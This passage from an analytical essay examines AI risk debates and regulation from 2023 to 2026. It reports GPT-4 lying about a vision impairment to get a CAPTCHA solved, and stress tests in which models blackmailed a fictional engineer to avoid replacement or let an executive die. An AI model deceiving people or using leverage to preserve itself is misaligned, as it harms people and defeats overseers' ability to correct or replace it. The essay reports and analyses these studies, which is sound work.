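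The summit produced no pause either. A minister told the UK Parliament about a new AI Safety Institute, which would test models, and a scientific review led by Bengio, which grew into the *International AI Safety Report*. Both were sensible because they would help governments find out how large the danger was.

### The drone that never flew

Two days after the extinction statement came out, a story spread that an American military drone had turned on its operator. The story came from a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in late May, where Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. The refusals kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When the trainers deducted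 points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the tower that the operator used to send orders.

Hamilton spoke as if this had happened, saying that "we" had been training the system. The society quoted him in its write-up of the conference, under a heading about whether Skynet was already here. On 1 June news sites reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in an Air Force test, and some readers thought a real person had died. An Air Force spokeswoman then denied that the service had run any such simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction from Hamilton, who said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and would not need to, because the outcome was plausible.

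The correction withdrew the story's only reported observation but left its reasoning unchanged. That reasoning resembles Wiener's example of a war-game machine that wins on points even though the country is lost. However, it depends on a particular design mistake, which is awarding the drone points for strikes its operator has not approved. Without that mistake, the drone would gain nothing by killing its operator.

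Experiments can test whether a trained agent would find such a loophole, and Hamilton could have cited real ones. OpenAI described a less frightening example in 2016, in which an agent that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and never finishing.

### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

In March 2023 many news stories reported that GPT-4 had pretended to be visually impaired so that it could hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Unlike the drone story, this one came from a real test, which OpenAI described in the system card it published with the model. A system card describes a model's risks and how the company tested for them.

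The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could gain resources and copy themselves. The tasks included getting people to do simple jobs through services such as TaskRabbit, a website for hiring casual workers. GPT-4 could not operate web pages by itself, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the results. The model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

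Short retellings usually included the lie but left out the testers, who had chosen the task and operated the browser. A reader could easily have imagined a program that ran into an obstacle while roaming the internet and decided by itself to hire help. The retellings also tended to omit the overall result, that the versions tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gaining resources on their own.

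The lie was still worth reporting because, in OpenAI's account, the model came up with the excuse itself and the worker believed it. The Future of Life Institute described the test fairly in its answers about the pause letter, writing that GPT-4 "could be prompted into tricking" a worker. That wording is hardly longer than the misleading version, and it acknowledges the testers' role.

### The distraction objection

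Gebru, Bender and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors replied to the pause letter within days, although it had cited their work in support. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it, and that fantasies of a machine apocalypse distract from those harms. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres complained, accurately, that the letter did not mention social justice or the harm that companies like OpenAI had already done. The letter did raise propaganda and job losses, and it asked for liability for harm caused by AI. *Nature* made the same case as the critics in the June editorial that Price later attacked, and critics were still making it in September 2026.

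The objection usually combines three claims: that companies gain from talk of extinction, that the scenarios lack support, and that attention is limited. Each could be true even if the others were false.

Critics who made the claim about companies were the most suspicious of motives. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Bender described corporate warnings as a manoeuvre that steers regulators towards imaginary scenarios. *Nature*'s editors thought that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Lazar and colleagues instead worried that companies were asking for regulation that would cement their power. That charge, regulatory capture, became a main theme of the fights over AI laws in 2024 and 2025.

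*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. Even if investment rose in 2023, talk of extinction may not have been the cause. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed people and attracted investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did raise money, that would not show that the money drew attention away from present harms. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. The industry was also divided. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, co-wrote one of the best-known essays against it.

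That essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the most careful case that the scenarios lack support. It argues that one species usually wipes out another by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does none of these, and it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran automatically, which Richards and colleagues expected to take a long time. Each advance along the way would give people a chance to see the danger growing and step in.

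This argument is about steps, so a critic can test it. Its weak point is the assumption that people will act when they reach a checkpoint, even though each new kind of automation will probably be profitable. It also applies much better to extinction than to permanent disempowerment, in which people might keep maintaining the machines.

Hanna and Bender went further, writing that language models cannot reason, comparing them to Magic 8 Balls and calling much of the research behind the warnings "junk science". They were right to complain that outsiders could not check OpenAI's results without access to its training data, but their description of what the models could do looks inaccurate in hindsight.

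Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic literature more systematically. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases and narrowed 233 entries to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative probabilities and definitions of dangerous AI that depend on machine consciousness. They also found little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies.

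This is good evidence that much of the peer-reviewed literature is weak. It is weaker evidence about the case as a whole because, as the paper acknowledges, blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and its search excluded them. The paper's political history is also questionable. It credits the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, though he is one of the best-known opponents of such warnings.

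### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Richards and colleagues also argued that making extinction a global priority must take time and money from something else, because governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many dangers. They compared extinction from AI with an asteroid strike, which could also end the species but gets little money because it is so improbable.

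The comparison works only if AI is about as unlikely as an asteroid to cause human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the asteroid risk at roughly one in a million per century. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate for an outcome such as human extinction was 5%, which is 50,000 times higher. These estimates are guesses, but they would have to be far too high for the two risks to be comparable.

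In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that one worry drives out another. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 members of the public: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about the catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, or to a control group that read none. To keep the writing consistent across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

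The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
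| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, and most of the changes in how they rated immediate harms were also increases. In the third experiment, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

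The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and is what one would expect if the distraction objection were right. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its estimate and unadjusted P value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which includes a slight drop but excludes one of 0.42.

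A more basic limitation of the experiments is that people could rate both dangers highly. A legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them, as does an editor with one front page or a foundation with one grant. Hoes and Gilardi did not study people making such choices. They also tested a single set of headlines, while the critics were worried about years of coverage. In a University of Zurich summary, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

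As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still calls the question contested. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. It also notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are unresolved.

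The events of 2023 fit either view. Von der Leyen used an extinction warning to promote a law that dealt mostly with present harms, which looks like the opposite of distraction. Britain set up an institute to test the most advanced models, and its staff might otherwise have worked on something else. Nobody can observe what either government would have done without the warnings. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued that people should talk about both kinds of harm, and Price argued that good regulation has to deal with both. They may be right that this is possible, but that doesn't establish how busy institutions behave.

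### Three manifestos

By 2023 accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible and see regulation as the main danger, were arguing with both the people who warned of extinction and the critics who pointed to present harms. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the three groups through one text from each: *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for existential risk; Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) for acceleration; and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) for present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev wanted prominent organisations that publish manifesto-style texts, but they used an individual for acceleration because accelerationists have few formal organisations.

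Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text: what future it describes, who wins and loses, what science is for, and how much people can still change. MIRI expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments build an international "off switch". Andreessen believes technology can solve every material problem if governments don't interfere. DAIR's researchers want affected communities to shape technology and to be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless the world adopts their own remedy, and that this narrows the choices policymakers consider.

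The resemblance is real, but the method exaggerates it. People write manifestos to persuade readers that the moment is decisive, so a sample of manifestos will contain many such claims. "This will happen unless we act" is also a conditional forecast, which may be right or wrong, and, unlike fatalism, it is a call to act. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. They see traces of the three outlooks in laws and government strategies around the world, but they say it is unclear whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

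## 2024 and 2025: hypothetical harms in fights over AI laws

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes that had never happened. His opponents predicted that programmers would be jailed, AI models would no longer be shared freely, companies would leave California and China would win. These harms were also hypothetical, but readers can check many of both sides' claims against the bill's published text.

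### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 calculations.

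The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
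- other harms of comparable severity.

The third item comes closest to loss of control. Human extinction is not on the list, and the definition leaves out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent that harm, and withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost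 of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

### The supporters' catastrophes

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) names dangerous weapons and attacks on infrastructure as growing risks that autonomous agents make worse. These scenarios closely match the bill's definitions, which makes the letter more useful to a legislator than the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023.

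The letter is less clear about likelihood. It calls the risks "probable and significant enough" to make testing necessary. That could mean that a catastrophe was more likely than not, which the letter gives no evidence for, or only that it was likely enough to justify a precaution. The four professors said they were uncertain about timing but saw "a real possibility" that some catastrophic risks would emerge within years rather than decades. Employees of leading AI companies were vaguer about timing. They warned in a statement, quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), that the most powerful models "may soon" widen access to biological weapons.

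In their one forecast with a date, Bengio and his co-signatories wrote that gutting the bill would be a historic mistake, and that this would become even more evident within a year, when the next generation of models came out. No critical harm occurred in that year. In mid-2025, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each added stronger safeguards to a new model because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. That is some support for requiring tests, though not for the claim that catastrophe was probable.

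The letter also responds poorly to the charge that the risks are science fiction. It argues that companies should not mind being accountable for imaginary risks, but they would have paid for audits, lawyers and safety plans whether or not the risks were real.

Supporters sometimes made the bill sound milder than it was. The professors wrote that it relied on companies' own assessments of risk, although the draft already required outside auditors. Wiener told critics in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the drafts before August allowed suits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

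### Jail, open source and departures

A letter organised by the start-up incubator Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", as quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The claim had a basis in early drafts of the bill, which required developers to certify facts about their models' risks under penalty of perjury. But an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have been enough for a conviction. Like an AI takeover story, the warning left out most of the steps leading to the harm. A developer would have had to spend over $100 million on a model and knowingly sign a false statement about it. A prosecutor would then have had to prove to a jury that the developer knew the statement was false, which Brookings notes is difficult and rare.

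The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was more careful. It warned on its podcast page that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" could lead to jail for perjury, which is roughly what the draft meant. In an August letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) added that nervous lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, so regulators would learn very little from the statements. That problem would arise even if nobody went to prison. In late August, legislators removed the perjury clause and left civil penalties for false statements.

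The predictions about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, concerned the shutdown requirement. Li (2024), a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* that this "kill switch" would "devastate" the open-source community and be a "death knell" for academic AI. She reasoned that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. But the final text required a shutdown only for models "controlled by a developer", which excluded copies on other people's computers. When Li wrote in early August, an amendment had already put that limit on modified copies, but the clause about original models remained ambiguous until the final version. She also wrote that academic models fell below the bill's thresholds, so her prediction about academic AI depended on universities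 someday training models that cost $100 million.

Open-source developers had a better reason to worry about the duty of reasonable care. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless, and the developer could not recall it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener thought the bill encouraged early precautions without unduly burdening open development. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought compliance would still be a significant burden after the amendments. Both could be right, since the burden would have depended on how dangerous the released models became.

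Opponents also predicted that the bill would drive people and companies out of California. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Wiener replied to similar claims that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, so moving the head office to Texas would not avoid it. a16z objected that the draft contained no such condition and that courts presume state laws do not apply outside the state. Its best evidence concerned product availability, since Apple and Meta had said they would withhold some AI features from the European Union because of its rules. Because the bill was vetoed, it is unknown whether companies would have treated California the same way.

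Critics of the bill exaggerated when they said that developers would need to "prove" their models safe. The draft asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Brookings concludes that such claims probably helped persuade legislators to replace this standard with the looser one of reasonable care.

### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, without repeating the claims about jail or a kill switch. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about how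 AI systems and their abilities were developing.

He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

Some of Newsom's reasons are stronger than others. If small models are dangerous, that is a better argument for a broader law, or a second one, than for no law. A threshold based on computing power can identify who should test for danger, even though it does not measure danger itself. His point about setting is stronger, because a model that helps run a power grid can do damage that the same model cannot do while editing recipes.

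Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. The new law kept the requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, along with protection for whistleblowers, but dropped much of what opponents had attacked.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
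|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training | More than 10^26 calculations, at any cost |
| Main damage threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
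| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The new law still used the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised. It reserved the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million and required a state department to review the definitions every year.

SB 53 also lists "evading the control" of a developer or user among the routes to catastrophe, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But loss of control counts as a reportable critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. An agent that escaped and broke into a company's servers would fall outside that clause unless somebody got hurt. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows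 that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The law thus separates stress tests from real events, a distinction many retellings blur.

Another provision bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, unless they speak reasonably and in good faith. On its face, this applies to companies that invent a danger as well as those that hide one. It does not apply to politicians, investors or campaigners.

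### The technopanic argument

While California's legislators were debating SB 1047, the technology-policy writers Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argued in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that fear appeals and exaggerated threats push policymakers towards rules that stop useful inventions. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They concede that AI can pose real threats and that many critics discuss them calmly.

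They list signs of panic: talk of godlike machines and the end times, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about what those controls would cost. They argue that the news media make the panic worse because each outlet needs a more outlandish claim than the last. They trace the escalation from an engineer's 2022 claim that a Google chatbot was sentient to a June 2023 *Time* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY".

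Some of the examples that Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors give fit well. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban he wanted. A proposal that risks war needs a very strong argument that the danger is real and that the ban would work. Other examples show how loosely they apply the label. One is from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who wrote that a superintelligence would probably cause extinction through competence and misaligned goals, not because it "turned evil or conscious". His claim is frightening, but he corrects the film version of the danger and describes a mechanism that readers can examine.

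Opponents of regulation also show the signs of panic. Li's essay warned that one state bill would cripple, shackle and devastate whole fields, and barely considered what the bill might prevent. Thierer's employer, the R Street Institute, joined the campaign against the bill, as its *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* shows. His employer's involvement gives readers a reason to check the technopanic argument, but does not refute it.

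History supports part of the argument. In July 1995 *Time* ran a cover story on "cyberporn" that relied on a student's study of how common online pornography was. Other researchers soon discredited the study, but a senator had already cited it in Congress. The following year Congress restricted indecent material online, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the law's main provisions. Cases like this show that journalists and politicians can turn weak evidence about a new technology into bad law within months. The fear of grey goo was also vivid but mistaken.

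But a list of false alarms leaves out the warnings that proved correct. In 1925 public health scientists warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison people. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and drivers burned leaded petrol for decades. Whether alarm looks foolish depends on whether one counts the scares over cyberporn and comic books or the warnings about lead and asbestos. Advanced AI is partly a communications medium and partly an industrial hazard, so it is not obvious which history applies. A danger that people prevented can also look like one that never existed. And no list of past scares could include a correct warning of human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

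Even a perfect record of past alarms would give only a starting estimate of whether a new one is right. If 19 out of 20 comparable alarms were false, someone who knew nothing else about the new alarm should give it a 5% chance of being right, which is far too high to ignore if the harm is a catastrophe. An experiment could then raise or lower that estimate, and its result can't be predicted from the history of panics. A result ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not would raise the probability to about 34%, while a result ten times as likely when the danger is not real would lower it to about 0.5%.

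### The regulatory capture charge

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models, and he asked that the rules spare smaller companies and open-source developers. The next month Marc Andreessen compared executives who called for regulation to the bootleggers who had profited from America's ban on alcohol while sincere campaigners supplied the moral case. In October Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. The argument is that a licence takes money and time, a large company can spare both, and a frightening story makes politicians more willing to require one.

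Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same charge. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". 404 Media reports that Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

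Clark's metaphor was easy for Sacks to attack because "creature" suggests a will and perhaps malice, and "unpredictable" would have been enough. But Sacks's claim was about strategy, so it requires evidence that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, or at least chooses its warnings, to win rules that hurt its rivals. Internal documents could show this, as could a pattern of lobbying for rules that bind competitors and spare Anthropic.

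The public record mostly contradicts the claim that Anthropic supports AI laws to burden its rivals with legal risk. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic. In 2024, according to Brookings, Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047 by preventing the attorney general from suing before harm was imminent. It would have had little reason to ask for that if it wanted to increase its rivals' legal risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 altogether, which suggests they didn't expect the bill to protect established companies.

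A milder version of the charge is still plausible, because SB 53 could help the largest companies against medium-sized competitors even though it spares the smallest. If complying cost $5 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million threshold. It would be less than 0.01% for a company earning $65 billion a year, the rate that Anthropic had reportedly reached by August 2026. Licensing, which Altman proposed in 2023 and SB 53 does not require, would have been a much higher barrier.

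Opponents of strict AI laws also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In its letter against SB 1047, a16z had disclosed investments in nearly 100 AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. These donations show which rules the donors wanted, but they are not evidence about whether an AI agent could escape human control.

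Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei responded a week after Sacks's post with a statement about how closely the company worked with the government, which addressed the question of loyalty but not the argument about competition. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes his view that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics".

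Amodei gave a more direct answer in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Baker's account was hearsay, and Anthropic called it "complete and utter nonsense", though a documented remark like that would be evidence for Sacks's theory. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the company tries to support rules that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones, for example through exemptions based on revenue or training costs. SB 53 supports that claim. Sacks answered that any AI agency would create long queues for approval, like the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues American driving licences. That is a fair objection to licensing, but SB 53 lets developers release a model without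 waiting for anyone's approval.

### Losing to China

Sacks also argued that regulation would handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits. In 2024 a16z had set up a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". Falling behind China is also a danger scenario, so claims about it need as much evidence as a story about an escaped agent.

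Vice President JD Vance made the argument to an international audience at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that restricting AI now would paralyse a promising technology. He also advised people to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, a milder version of the regulatory capture charge. Without naming China, he warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance and military purposes, and that countries which bought their subsidised technology would end up under their control.

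In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that America would beat China by innovating faster rather than by copying European regulation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the bill. Trump revived the proposal in November, predicting that China would easily catch up unless one federal standard replaced the states' rules. In December he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

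For a state safety law to cause an American defeat, several things have to happen:

1. The law slows down American developers.
2. The delay is large compared with their lead.
3. Chinese developers overtake them, despite their own rules and limited access to advanced chips.
4. Being ahead gives China a lasting military or economic advantage.
5. The United States cannot catch up again.

The campaigners were right that Chinese companies were close competitors. Three weeks before Vance's speech, DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one in reasoning. The campaigners' claim that state laws would make the United States lose its lead has much weaker support. When the House voted for the ban, no state had passed a law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, so nobody could have measured the delay such a law caused. States had passed other AI laws, on deepfakes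 and hiring for example, but the campaigners would have had to show that those laws slowed the laboratories competing with China.

The third step depends partly on what China does. Kahn points out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's, and Bengio and the other professors described SB 1047 as less restrictive than similar rules in China. Sacks's claim that China won't adopt the same constraints may still be true of safety tests. The fourth and fifth steps depend on what the race is for. A country that builds a slightly better chatbot may lose its lead a month later. A lasting defeat is easier to imagine if AI soon becomes powerful enough to decide wars or rapidly improve itself, but anyone who expects AI to become that powerful soon also has a strong reason to worry about losing control of it.

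The strength of the China argument depends on the policy. In a hypothetical case where American developers are six months ahead, a reporting law that delayed them by two weeks a year would take 13 years to erase their lead, other things being equal. A six-month pause that only Americans observed would erase it in six months. The China argument is therefore a serious objection to a unilateral pause and a weak one to SB 53. Vance, Cruz and Trump did not say how likely defeat was, when it would come, or how much delay the state laws would cause.

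## 2025 to June 2026: how laboratory tests were retold as news

The fights over state laws were about harms that nobody had observed. In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of a test in which its newest model, working for a fictional company, tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. Within five weeks the story had reached a congressional hearing, and in 2026 guests on American business television were still giving conflicting accounts of it.

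### What a stress test can establish

A stress test can show that a behaviour is possible under stated conditions, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. If a model blackmails somebody in a contrived situation, that disproves the claim that such models never do, and the developer has something to fix. The frequency in ordinary use also depends on how often people put the model in a similar situation, and researchers pick test situations because they are extreme.

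Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 84% of test runs and would do so just as often in real deployments that resemble the test. If one real deployment in 1,000 resembles the test, about one in 1,200 will involve blackmail. If only one in 100,000 does, about one in 119,000 will. The 84% comes from the experiment, but the share of deployments that resemble the test is a guess, and the estimate depends mostly on that share.

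### The blackmail tests

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described asking the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Researchers gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement.

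Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when the emails implied that the values differed. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic wrote that extreme actions like blackmail were "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and that Claude was nearly always open about what it was doing. The 84% figure is compatible with "rare" because it comes from a single scenario, while "rare" describes everything Anthropic tried.

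In June 2025 Anthropic published a broader study of 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported five of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

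The 79% that Nolan called the lowest rate was the lowest only among these five. Other models misbehaved less often, according to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, a news report on the study. Anthropic left two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, out of its main results because they frequently misunderstood the scenario. In an adapted version, o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Rates also changed when the researchers altered details of the scenario, so Claude Opus 4 has no single blackmail rate. Such changes are one reason it could score 84% in May and 96% in June.

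The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually leave a model more room to object or find another way. In another scenario, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most models did so in some runs. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived" and even less probable than the blackmail scenario.

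### From the system card to Congress

Some early coverage was accurate. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), described an ability, which a stress test can establish. Entrepreneur's headline, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, presented the same result as a forecast about the reader. The article described the fictional company, but people who saw only the headline would not learn that the scenario was invented or that the model lacked alternatives.

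The same article simplified a second finding, reporting that Claude would lock users out of systems or email the media and the police if they involved it in a crime. Anthropic had written that Claude would "frequently" do such things when researchers gave it command-line access, showed it egregious wrongdoing and told it something like "take initiative".

After the June study, coverage dropped even the word "likely". Live Science's headline, *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*, stated the result as a general fact about chatbots. Harvey, in *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, told readers that their helpful assistant was "just one shutdown threat away from becoming your blackmailer". This was a joke, but it is easier to remember than Harvey's note a few lines earlier that the behaviour came from controlled experiments.

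On 25 June 2025 a House committee held a hearing about competition with China in AI. The blogger Zvi reprinted an account of it in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, then asked Jack Clark of Anthropic about research in which Claude had "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". The engineer was fictional and was not a chief engineer in the original research, but this error did no harm.

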